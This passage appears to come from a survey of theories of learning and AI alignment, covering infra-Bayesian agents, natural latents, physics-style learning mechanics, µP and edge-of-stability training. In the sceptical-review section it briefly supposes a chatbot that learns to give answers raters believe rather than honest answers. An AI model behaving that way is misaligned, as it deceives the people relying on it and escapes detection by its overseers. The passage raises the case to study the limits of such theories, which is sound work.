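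Theorems about learning in this framework put a limit on regret, the difference between what an agent earns and what it could have earned with better knowledge. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves such limits for an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. For certain families of hypotheses, the agent's average earnings approach what it could have guaranteed itself if it had known from the start which set of distributions described each machine. The theorem assumes that one of the agent's hypotheses is correct, but this is much easier to satisfy than the usual Bayesian assumption, because a hypothesis has to describe only some features of the world. The limits still depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. Inequalities such as "this machine pays at least 40 cents on average" are about the most natural way to state partial knowledge, but Kosoy found that the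 limits on regret are often poor when each hypothesis takes this form.

Experiments began only recently. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent. When given a single distribution, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

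Their most informative test used two slot-machine arms that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm also loses 1,000 on rare occasions. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not assign one.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
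| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

A cautious agent does much better than a Bayesian agent that badly misjudges the risk, and about the same as one that judges it correctly. In mostly safe worlds, caution loses a lot of reward. The arms differ by 0.4 a pull, so a regret of 39.6 equals the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times. The test also leaves out the case the theory is mainly meant for, where the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Both kinds of agent had the true world among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian agent that failed did so because it had the wrong odds.

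In a second test, closer to the intended problem, an unknown and possibly hostile process reset the payout probabilities at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guaranteed it an average payout of at least 0.4. It would have kept doing so however well the first arm paid. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would pull the same arm.

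They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money if it expects the agent to leave a second, smaller prize behind. The agent made the better choice at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew all the rules in advance, so it had nothing to learn. All these problems involve few hypotheses and no changing state. Extending the method to larger problems, where the agent would need something like a neural network to represent its beliefs, "remains open". No computer-checked proof of the infra-Bayesian theorems appears to exist.

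### Natural latents

Even an agent that reasoned and chose well might divide the world into concepts that people could not understand. Wentworth asks what makes a variable in Alice's model refer to an actual apple. A similar question is when a variable in Alice's model corresponds to anything in Bob's. Two models can make identical predictions and still have quite different internal structures.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a correspondence is certain. Let X₁ and X₂ be two observable parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent variable, one that a model uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

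- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. The error, ε_med, is the mutual information that they still share given Λ.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ. The error, ε_red, is the largest uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part, H(Λ|X₁) or H(Λ|X₂), in bits.

Temperature is the standard example. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium are statistically independent once the temperature is known, and a careful measurement of either chunk reveals the temperature.

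The central theorem links any variable Λ that satisfies mediation to any variable Λ′ that satisfies redundancy:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In other words, Λ determines Λ′, up to the stated error. The reason is easiest to see when both errors are zero. X₁ and X₂ are then independent given Λ, and each determines Λ′. Two independent variables can each determine the same quantity only if it is constant, so Λ′ is fixed once Λ is known.

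Suppose that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable satisfying mediation. If Alice's is a natural latent, then by the theorem it is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. This is because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's is a function of each only if it satisfies redundancy. If both Alice's and Bob's variables are natural latents, each determines the other.

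A coin of unknown bias shows how the approximations work. Suppose that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and that X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so ε_med is exactly zero. Let Λ′ record whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, unless the bias is within a few hundredths of one half. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation lowers this to 0.058 bits.

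The majority is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation: even given the majority, a batch with 90% heads is evidence that the other batch will have about 90%. The exact bias has the opposite fault, because one batch determines it only to within about 0.016, the standard deviation √(0.5 × 0.5/1000) for a fair coin. Rounding the bias reduces one fault at the expense of the other. If Alice rounds to the nearest 0.01, the two batches will often give different values. If she rounds to the nearest 0.1, a first batch with 54% heads still gives her information about the second that the rounded value, 0.5, leaves out.

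### A repaired theorem and a related theory

Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser, "stochastic" definition, which requires only that once one part is known, the other adds almost nothing about Λ. Neither part has to reveal Λ. A reader of their work gave the example of a foggy mirror and goosebumps, which both depend on the temperature of a room. Knowing the temperature makes them nearly independent, and anyone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at their skin. Yet neither reveals the exact temperature. If the mirror fogs over at about the same temperature as goosebumps appear, though, both reveal whether the room is above or below that temperature, which is a coarser variable. The coin's exact bias fits even the looser definition less well, because a second batch as long as the first adds about half a bit of information about the bias,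 however long the batches are.

In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025 that an approximate stochastic latent always comes with a deterministic one, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw that nobody could repair. Working with language models, Lorell (2026) proved the theorem by a different route in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* and checked the proof in Lean. Under the theorem, any two observables with finitely many values have a deterministic latent whose total error is at most a constant C times that of any stochastic one.

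The first proof gave C = 1771, which is too large to be much use. A stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits would guarantee only that a deterministic one exists with an error below 17.7 bits. Other contributors soon brought C below 7, which lowers that bound to 0.07 bits, and showed that the best possible value is above 2. They also extended the theorem to any number of observables. One reader had independently written out the conjecture in Lean before the proof appeared. The proof worked for that version too, which is good evidence that Lorell had proved the intended statement.

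Some systems have no natural latent, even an approximate one. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that Bob's variable contains the information in Alice's, but the function that extracts it might be very hard to find or compute. The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world about which the two models make the same predictions. An AI system that predicts much better than people do would match their predictions about only some parts of the world.

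Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation studies shared concepts by looking at how information is stored. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (November 2025), contrasts it with Shannon's theory, which deals with encoding information that the user must read in full. Eisenstat asks how to organize information when each question needs only part of it. A compressed archive of medical records takes up little space, but finding one patient's blood type may mean unpacking all of it. A filing cabinet takes up more space, but the blood type can be found in a single folder. *Condensation and Relevance*, a follow-up to the review, calls this property "local relevance". Facts that many questions depend on are stored separately, like temperature in a description of a gas, and the theory treats these pieces as concepts.

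Wentworth and Lorell see signs that neural networks share concepts with people and with one another, such as the success of methods that merge separately trained networks. They have also described how to look for stochastic latents in data by searching for three variables such that each makes the other two independent. Nobody appears to have published such a search inside a trained network, or a comparable test of condensation.

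## The case for theory in the style of physics

Physics-style modellers start with trained networks, which logical induction, infra-Bayesianism and natural latents do not yet cover. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a paper on learning mechanics that Simon and thirteen colleagues published in April 2026 and revised in November, is the fullest statement of their position. The title is a forecast about networks with many layers, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that many people doubt it.

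They think a neural network is an unusually good subject for a theory of this kind. Anyone who trains a network already knows its equation of motion, the gradient descent rule, and can repeat the run with one setting changed. Astronomers had to infer the laws of planetary motion from observations, and they can't rerun the solar system with a heavier Jupiter. The word "mechanics" comes from a comparison with moving objects. During training, gradients push the network through the space of possible parameter settings until it settles near a minimum of the loss, much as a ball settles in a valley.

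Simon and colleagues offer five kinds of evidence that a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, such as deep linear networks, as physicists can solve the hydrogen atom.
- Large networks become easier to describe when theorists treat their width or depth as infinite, as physicists do with the number of particles in a gas.
- Some overall measurements follow simple laws, including the scaling laws that relate a network's loss to its size, its data and the computation spent on training.
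- Theorists have begun to separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate and width that developers choose before training.
- Networks of different designs, trained on different data, often turn out alike, which suggests a common cause.

### A law about curvature

One of the simple laws concerns how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters. With a single parameter x, the loss near a minimum is roughly L(x) = ½ax², where a is the curvature. The gradient is ax, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η takes x to

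x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x.

x converges to the minimum when the curvature a is below 2/η. Above that threshold, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. With a learning rate η of 0.1, the threshold is 20, so a curvature of 19 multiplies x by −0.9 at every step and a curvature of 21 multiplies it by −1.1.

A real network has many directions, each with its own curvature, and the largest curvature is called the network's sharpness. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained several kinds of network, using all the training data at every step. The sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value. The quadratic model gives the right boundary, but it also implies that training should diverge just beyond it, which did not happen.

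Later work explained why by adding the next term in the expansion of the loss. With that term included, growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again. By 2025 Cohen and colleagues could describe the whole course of training in realistic networks as smooth descent on the loss plus a penalty for curvature, and their predictions closely matched experiments. As with the pendulum, theorists found what the simplest model got wrong and corrected it. The result also has a limited regime of validity, since it does not yet fully cover training on small random batches of data, the usual method. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

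### Typical cases and worst cases

Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees that hold in every case. Classical learning theory had aimed for such guarantees by proving limits on how much worse a network could do on new data than on its training data. These limits usually depended on how wide a range of functions the network could represent.

A 2016 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed the problem with theoretical limits on the gap between a network's accuracy on training data and on new data, when those limits depend only on the type of network and the training method. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), by LawrenceC, a researcher who writes on the forum LessWrong, describes the experiment. Zhang and colleagues trained networks to sort pictures into ten categories, then replaced the labels with random ones and trained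 again. The networks still reached almost zero loss on the training pictures, and took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long. But random labels teach nothing about new pictures, so a network trained on them can expect to label only one new picture in ten correctly. Because the same limit has to cover both correct and random labels, it must allow for a gap of about 90 percentage points, which makes it useless for predicting how well the network does with the correct labels.

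The experiment did not rule out every kind of guarantee. One reader pointed out that a standard textbook from 2014 already covered limits that vary with the complexity of the function a network learns, so theorists could still have looked for a better measure of complexity. Simon and colleagues would rather predict what happens with the kind of data that networks receive in practice. Such predictions are useful for judging how a training run will probably turn out, but they are less reassuring to people like Kosoy, who want proofs because testing gives little confidence about new kinds of system.

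Simon and colleagues also set seven standards for a mature theory. It should be fundamental, starting from the equations of training and eventually explaining any assumptions made along the way. It should be mathematical, and predictive enough that simple, repeatable measurements can confirm each major result. It should be comprehensive, with one account of the training process, the network's internal representations and its final parameters. It should also be intuitive, useful, and humble about what it cannot describe. Kosoy and Wentworth would accept most of this list. They differ from Simon and colleagues mainly over prediction, because a theorem about natural latents can be worth having before anyone knows how to measure them in a network.

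### Boilers and safety valves

Simon and colleagues give two reasons to expect a theory of training to make AI safer. First, governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and a theory would identify the quantities that matter. Second, a theory could support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers in that field often assume that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and that any one input involves only a few concepts. A theory of training might show when these assumptions hold and how the structures they describe form. This approach would also require finding some definitions, since the paper's ten open problems include how to define a network's "features" formally.

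Jesse Hoogland made a historical argument for theory in a 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. Engineers improved the steam engine by trial and error, and pushed it to pressures nobody understood. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee then recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. Hoogland compared the wrought iron to AI systems designed to be easier to interpret, the safety valves to guardrails, and the pressure tests to tests for dangerous capabilities before release.

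According to Hoogland, the committee also wanted long-term research into what would happen as pressures rose. Within a few decades physicists had developed thermodynamics, and later they developed a theory that explained heat by the motion of particles. Hoogland thinks AI is at the earlier stage. Scaling laws, which resemble the first gas laws, predict overall performance but are much less reliable at predicting when a particular ability will appear or fail.

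The comparison works for the order of events, but it doesn't show how much safety depends on theory. The committee's practical advice needed no thermodynamics, so someone who puts testing and guardrails first could cite the same history. Engineers could also learn from a burst boiler because the failure was obvious and most people survived it, whereas Wentworth fears that an alignment failure might not be obvious in time.

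### How far the comparison with physics goes

Ziming Liu, who takes a physicist's approach to studying small neural networks, lists the differences between physics and AI in *What's the difference* (January 2026). Physicists began with objects of human size and needed centuries to build instruments for observing atoms and galaxies. They still don't know whether the particles they call fundamental have parts. AI researchers know the smallest parts of their subject, such as weights and neurons, and the largest object in it, the whole network. They can observe any level in between whenever they like. Liu concludes that every large-scale behaviour must, in principle, have an explanation in terms of small-scale mechanisms.

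Finding a simple and useful explanation is a separate problem, and Liu admits to having no idea how to connect the levels in general. Some of the levels, such as a "circuit" of cooperating neurons, don't even have a clear definition. Liu also calls AI systems closed, because researchers train them and know exactly how they evolve. But the training data usually come from outside, and knowing the training rule does not explain the structure of human language.

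Mathematics also starts from known basic parts, its axioms, but Liu considers it harder than a physics of AI. Mathematicians mostly work upwards from axioms, while researchers studying neural networks can start at any level. Levels are also harder to define in mathematics, because its symbolic spaces can be infinite, whereas a network has a smallest part and an outer boundary. Mathematicians also insist on rigour, which often makes their work less faithful to real systems. Liu complains that interpretability can turn into storytelling and has no agreed standard for a complete explanation. A physics of AI would begin by recording what happens, preferably in toy models small enough to understand thoroughly.

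Critics who believe in larger models ask why findings from toy models should carry over. Liu answers that an effect seen in a small model may grow in a large one, shrink, or turn into a different effect with the same cause. Liu is betting that many effects will grow or change, and would side more firmly with the critics if they all shrank. That is a fair test, though academics can't run all of it because they can't afford to train the largest models.

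Liu is less optimistic than Simon and colleagues about the subject's progress. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (December 2025), Liu compares the subject with astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of planets before Johannes Kepler found the laws of their motion and Isaac Newton explained them. Liu argues that it is too early to look for AI's version of Newtonian mechanics, and that researchers first need to collect many more phenomena, including ones too modest or too puzzling to make a publishable story.

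Lauren Greenspan's *Is AI Physical?* argues that good predictions on the available data don't show that a model has the right structure. Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles predicted the planets' motions as well as Kepler's laws did, but only Kepler's account remained consistent with Newton's theory of gravity. Physicists also judge a theory by whether it identifies causes and whether it agrees with established theories where both apply. Greenspan thinks AI safety could use these habits, along with physicists' skill at choosing the level of detail that suits a question. Physics might also show that some things about AI systems are impossible to predict, such as every way an agent could interact with the world.

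Greenspan is also wary of these habits. Theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, and treating everything as a bell curve may work badly on text scraped from the web. Physicists' intuitions may also succeed in physics only because centuries of established theory support them. If so, physicists who move to AI could stay just as confident in their intuitions without the knowledge that justified that confidence.

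### A sceptical review and the replies

In *Quick Paper Review*, from late April 2026, LawrenceC thought the learning mechanics paper made a better case that some theory would exist than that the theory would be broad or useful. The main practical success was a method for scaling hyperparameters. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider, which forces developers to search for it again on an expensive full-sized model. Theorists of very wide networks worked out how to adjust the initial parameters and the learning rate so that the best setting stays almost the same at every width. Developers can then find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

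LawrenceC argued that even here, developers could have found the rules by experiment or from a toy model. Engineers had told LawrenceC that academic theories of this kind did not help them work with large language models. The field had otherwise mostly explained effects that people already knew about. The work on curvature partly fits this description. The measurements came before the explanation, but the later models also made detailed predictions that experiments confirmed.

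For alignment, the most important objection is that learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned, let alone provide a rigorous way to audit it. Suppose one chatbot has learned to give honest answers and another to give answers that raters believe. If both get the same ratings in training, a theory of average loss may describe them equally well without revealing the problem with the second.

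Simon and colleagues largely accept this division of labour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect all three to be necessary. They reply that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Besides hyperparameter scaling, they mention better training algorithms and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. They answer the complaint about decades of failure by pointing out that deep learning's success is recent, that it has given theorists many new phenomena to explain, and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop.

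Simon and colleagues give two replies to those who ask why people should build a theory if AI systems will soon understand themselves. They expect breakthroughs to come from scientists working with AI, not from AI working alone. They also argue that people need a theory they can read themselves unless they trust AI systems to police one another. This second argument would still apply if AI systems did most of the theoretical work.

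Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on physics-inspired theories of neural networks, defended the field in a discussion with LawrenceC. Vaintrob imagined people before the Second World War who feared that the sun might destroy the Earth. Their physics consisted of rough rules, an exact solution for hydrogen, some limiting cases and a few instruments, each of which explained only a little of the sun's behaviour. Physicists eventually built a much fuller theory from such pieces, so abandoning them because they explained so little would have been a mistake.

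LawrenceC replied that by the late 1920s physicists already knew the sun was made of hydrogen and helium. They also had a good idea of where its energy came from, because four hydrogen nuclei weigh about 0.7% more than the helium nucleus they can form. Deep learning theorists, by contrast, had only rudimentary ideas about how training produces capable systems. LawrenceC favoured more research on theory, but thought learning mechanics had "dropped the level of ambition so much as to be uninteresting". A new theory should provide a clear insight that older ones lacked, as relativity and quantum mechanics did.

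The discussion partly changed LawrenceC's mind. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* credits the research on very wide networks with cumulative progress and with predictions that held up in practice. LawrenceC had seen the scaling method as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, and had missed the earlier work at Google Brain that Yang built on. LawrenceC still considered a theory of why networks generalize, and of which features they learn, "far from established", and did not think the scaling method itself was relevant to safety.

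### Networks or data

One reader of the review drew a different lesson from theory's limited success with the leading language models. The reader argued that the theory of the learning process had become quite sophisticated, so its failure to explain these models suggested that the explanation lay in the data. The "no free lunch" theorem supports part of this argument. It implies that no learning method does well on arbitrary data, so a network that generalizes must be using some structure that its training data share with the new task.

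LawrenceC answered that the theorem also requires a suitable learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Learning theory had plenty of sophisticated mathematics in 2016 too, and it proved even less relevant to real networks. The failure of one kind of theory also doesn't show that another will succeed, because there may be no adequate explanation of either kind.

Hoogland also puts data first, for a testable reason. Training the same network design on different data gives completely different models, whereas different designs often develop similar internal representations when trained on the same data. Simon and colleagues report one case in which image generators of different designs produced almost identical pictures from the same random input. They add that the extent of such similarity is uncertain, and that some of the apparent similarity depends on how researchers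 measure it.

Their own answer is that a complete account needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. Zhang's experiment supports this, since changing only the labels stopped the networks from generalizing. But the theory of data has barely begun. The reader who argued for it gave the example of writing code in Ruby, writing code in Python and designing a jet turbine. The first two tasks are clearly more alike, but it is unclear how a theorist could tell this from the three loss functions alone.

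### What the theory will leave out

Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to give up some detail about networks in exchange for insight, just as a map has to leave out detail to be smaller than the world. They expect a theory of large language models to take considerable time. They also concede that a theory of training cannot by itself explain what a network's internal states mean. No one can write a formula that tells cats from dogs by pixel brightness, which is why people train networks to do it.

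Simon and colleagues also want learning mechanics to have a stated regime of validity, as theories in physics do. They predict that it will fail for many networks that are small, built by hand or otherwise unusual, and they accept this in exchange for a simple theory of the networks they care about.

They also identify an unproved assumption behind much of the existing work and call it the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a real network approximates an infinitely large one, much as a weather forecaster's grid of points approximates the continuous atmosphere, so making a network larger mainly reduces the error of the approximation. Nobody has yet stated the hypothesis precisely, but Simon and colleagues say it would be false if a network's finite size gave a general benefit that developers could not get in any other way.

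## Statistical mechanics applied to neural networks

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that explains the temperature and pressure of a gas through the average behaviour of its molecules. Theorists have applied the same methods to neural networks, whose parameters, like the molecules, are too numerous to follow one by one. Experiments have supported some of the results much better than others.

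### A network simple enough to solve

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network that multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by a second, without the nonlinear step that ordinary networks apply between layers. This network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its training is still complicated because the effect of each weight depends on weights in the other layer.

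Suppose the network has to learn the features of five animals and five plants. The animals share three features, the plants share three others, and each of the ten species has one feature of its own. Saxe and colleagues' method separates the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. Here the "typical animal" and the "typical plant" are modes with s = 4. The modes that distinguish one animal from another, or one plant from another, have s = 1.

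For each mode, let a be the weight from the input to the hidden layer and b the weight from the hidden layer to the output. Their product, u = ab, measures how much of the mode the network has learned, and learning is complete when u = s. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, it follows that

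τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because u is small, then speeds up, and slows down again as u approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of a mode, starting from u₀:

t = (τ/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀].

From u₀ = 0.01, a mode with s = 4 reaches its halfway point after 0.75τ, and a mode with s = 1 after 2.3τ. At 0.75τ the network has learned only 4% of the weaker mode, so it learns what animals have in common well before it learns what distinguishes a canary from a salmon. This order depends on having two layers. A single layer would follow τ du/dt = s − u and reach the halfway point of every mode after about 0.69τ, regardless of strength.

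The network also temporarily attributes the salmon's special feature to the canary. At 1.5τ it has learned the typical animal almost completely but only 17% of the differences between animals, so its output for the canary gives that feature a strength of 0.17. The strength later falls back to the correct value of zero. *Neural networks* (2023), a review chapter, lists such "semantic illusions" among the patterns in children's development that deep linear networks reproduce qualitatively.

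The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights already line up with the modes. To test how much these assumptions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights, and then a nonlinear one, on 32 items with 1,000 features each. The formula approximated both reasonably well, although the networks learned somewhat later than it predicted. Saxe and colleagues warned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depended on the task. Researchers have since found that realistic networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, which supports the general order of learning but not the exact times.

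### Infinite width

A network's width is the number of neurons in a layer. Making it infinite simplifies the mathematics, but the result depends on how theorists scale the output. In a network with one hidden layer of n neurons, for example, the output can be written as a constant c times the sum of the neurons' contributions. At the start of training, the contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so if each has a size of about 1, their sum has a size of about √n. Setting c = 1/√n therefore gives a starting output of size about 1 at any width.

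Suppose training has to change the output by 1. With 10,000 neurons and c = 1/√n = 0.01, the contributions must change by 100 in total, or 0.01 per neuron. With c = 1/n = 0.0001, they must change by 10,000 in total, or 1 per neuron. As n grows, the change per neuron shrinks toward zero under the first scaling but stays at 1 under the second. In the first limit, which theorists call "lazy", the network fits its data without changing its features (the patterns its neurons respond to), whereas in the second, "rich" limit, the features change.

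Simon and colleagues reproduce a 2019 experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that shows both kinds of behaviour in a network of only 200 neurons, trained to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three neurons' directions. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

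Lazy networks are much easier to analyse because their output is nearly linear in their parameters. Theorists can accurately predict how well these networks will do on new data. But the same theory often overestimates how much data ordinary networks need, because they can learn useful features. Lazy behaviour may still matter in practice. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished language model, is close to the lazy regime.

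### Corrections for finite width

Roberts, Yaida and Hanin (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, kept the usual scaling and made the width large but finite. Under that scaling, neurons in an infinitely wide network don't interact, so the network learns no features. At finite width, each layer adds interactions of size roughly 1/width. These accumulate across layers, so their total effect depends on r, the ratio of depth to width. A prediction consists of the infinite-width result, a correction proportional to r, and smaller terms starting with r².

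This is a controlled approximation, like Bernoulli's formula for the pendulum. A network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons has a depth-to-width ratio r of 0.01, so the first omitted term is on the order of 0.0001. With 50 layers of 100 neurons, r is 0.5 and the omitted term is on the order of 0.25, which is too large to ignore. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin argue that infinitely wide networks are not really deep, because their r is zero. Roberts notes in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) that a finite network has fewer parameters than an infinite one but, oddly, needs a more complicated description.

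Real language models have shapes for which r is small. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Yizhou Liu and Jeff Gore, 2026) estimates that the best width for one family is about 64 times the depth, or r ≈ 0.016. This estimate doesn't test the corrections. Language models also have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and raise the value of r at which a network trains best. Observing feature learning wouldn't test the corrections either, because networks in the rich limit learn features even when r is zero.

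### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

Maximal update parameterization (µP), the method for reusing a small model's learning rate on a large one, came from the rich limit. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Greg Yang and colleagues found that without µP the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192 neurons.

The smallest example of the problem is a linear network with one input, one output and n hidden neurons. Its output is (V·U)x, where U and V are lists of n weights. Under the standard scaling, each weight in U starts at about 1 in size and each weight in V at about 1/√n. One training step adds θU to V, where θ is a number that depends on the data but not on the width. This changes the output by θ(U·U)x, and U·U is about n. For x = 1, the change is about 100θ at a width of 100 and 10,000θ at a width of 10,000, so a learning rate that suits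 the narrow network can make training diverge in the wide one. µP starts the weights in V at about 1/n and also divides their learning rate by n, which makes the change about θ at every width. For Adam, a widely used training algorithm, µP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by eight when the network becomes eight times wider.

Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which then beat the published results for that model. The tuning used only 7% as much compute as the full training run. They also transferred settings from a 13-million-parameter model to BERT-large (350 million parameters) and again beat the published results. Many developers have since used variants of µP.

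Later tests have cast doubt on the explanation. µP assumes that training updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than its weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this factor while training language models. The factor soon fell to about 1 at every width, so for most of training the wider networks did not need the smaller updates that µP prescribes.

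Kosson and colleagues attribute µP's success mainly to weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. In the long run, the size of an update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ). When a network is made 16 times wider, µP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative updates become four times smaller. If λ is multiplied by 16, the relative updates stay the same size, which cancels the effect of µP's rule. Learning rates transferred well only when λ was increased in this way. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP mostly acts as a warm-up, a period of cautious steps at the start of training, and they could largely replace it with an explicit warm-up. Yang and colleagues had listed weight decay among the settings that µP does not transfer.

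The method has also done worse than simple curve-fitting. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, trained models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters and fitted a formula for the best learning rate. In this formula, the rate falls by about 14% when the model doubles in size and about 22% when the data double. They then used both methods to train models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The models trained with the fitted formula did consistently better on English and Chinese multiple-choice exams.

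Zhou and colleagues tested one type of model and combined µP with newer rules for depth, weight decay and training length, so one of those additions may be at fault. Still, their result supports LawrenceC's suspicion that developers could have found such rules by experiment. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory of µP describes very wide networks and does not fully explain why the method works at ordinary widths.

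### Sharpness at the edge of stability

The quadratic model's threshold for sharpness, 2/η, beyond which each step overshoots by more than the last, has held up better. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 5,000 photographs with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. After the sharpness passed 200, the parameters swung back and forth along the direction of greatest curvature, and the swings grew as the quadratic model predicts. The loss spiked about 215 steps later, then continued to fall unevenly while the sharpness stayed near 200.

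In another run, Cohen and colleagues waited until the sharpness had settled at 200 and then lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at 300. They also tried momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. For two common versions, with a momentum setting β, the quadratic formula gives thresholds of

(2 + 2β)/η and (2 + 2β)/[(1 + 2β)η].

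With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the predicted sharpness thresholds for the two versions of the algorithm are 380 and about 136. In experiments with several values of β, the sharpness rose to the predicted threshold for each version and stayed there. Predicting the new threshold correctly after the algorithm is changed is a much harder test of a model than fitting the original data.

Developers could avoid the threshold by taking very small steps, but training would be slow. On a standard image classifier, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when the steps were tiny, so staying below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009. A smaller network took 3,700 steps to train at a learning rate low enough to stay below the threshold, compared with 1,000 at a higher rate.

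*Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also reproduces the effect, using a simple function on which gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η. The paper rigorously analyses why this happens in a large region around the solution.

With small random batches, the sharpness depends on the learning rate and batch size but doesn't settle at a fixed value. It rises less in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks, and it doesn't rise at all in the infinitely wide lazy limit.

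### Predicting the scaling laws

For P tokens of data, the usual form of a scaling law is

L = L₀ + c/P^α,

where L₀ is the loss that no amount of data can remove. The exponent α determines how much extra data an improvement needs. Developers measure it by training many models, but Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no theory could reliably predict it in advance across realistic settings.

The most direct attempt is *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). It starts from the fact that a word gives less information about later words the further away they are. In the paper's data, the correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). A sample of P tokens has random noise of about 1/√P, so a network can detect only correlations stronger than that. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest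 useful context, which grows as P^(1/(2β)).

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. Cagnetta and colleagues find that the remaining uncertainty, beyond what no context can remove, falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the longest useful context for n gives

α = γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives α = 0.185. Ten times as much data then makes the useful context 3.7 times longer and removes about 35% of the reducible loss, the part above L₀. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted α is 0.141. Without being adjusted to fit the results, both predictions agreed well with the losses of networks they trained from scratch. When rescaled as the theory predicted, the learning curves for different context lengths fell approximately on a single curve.

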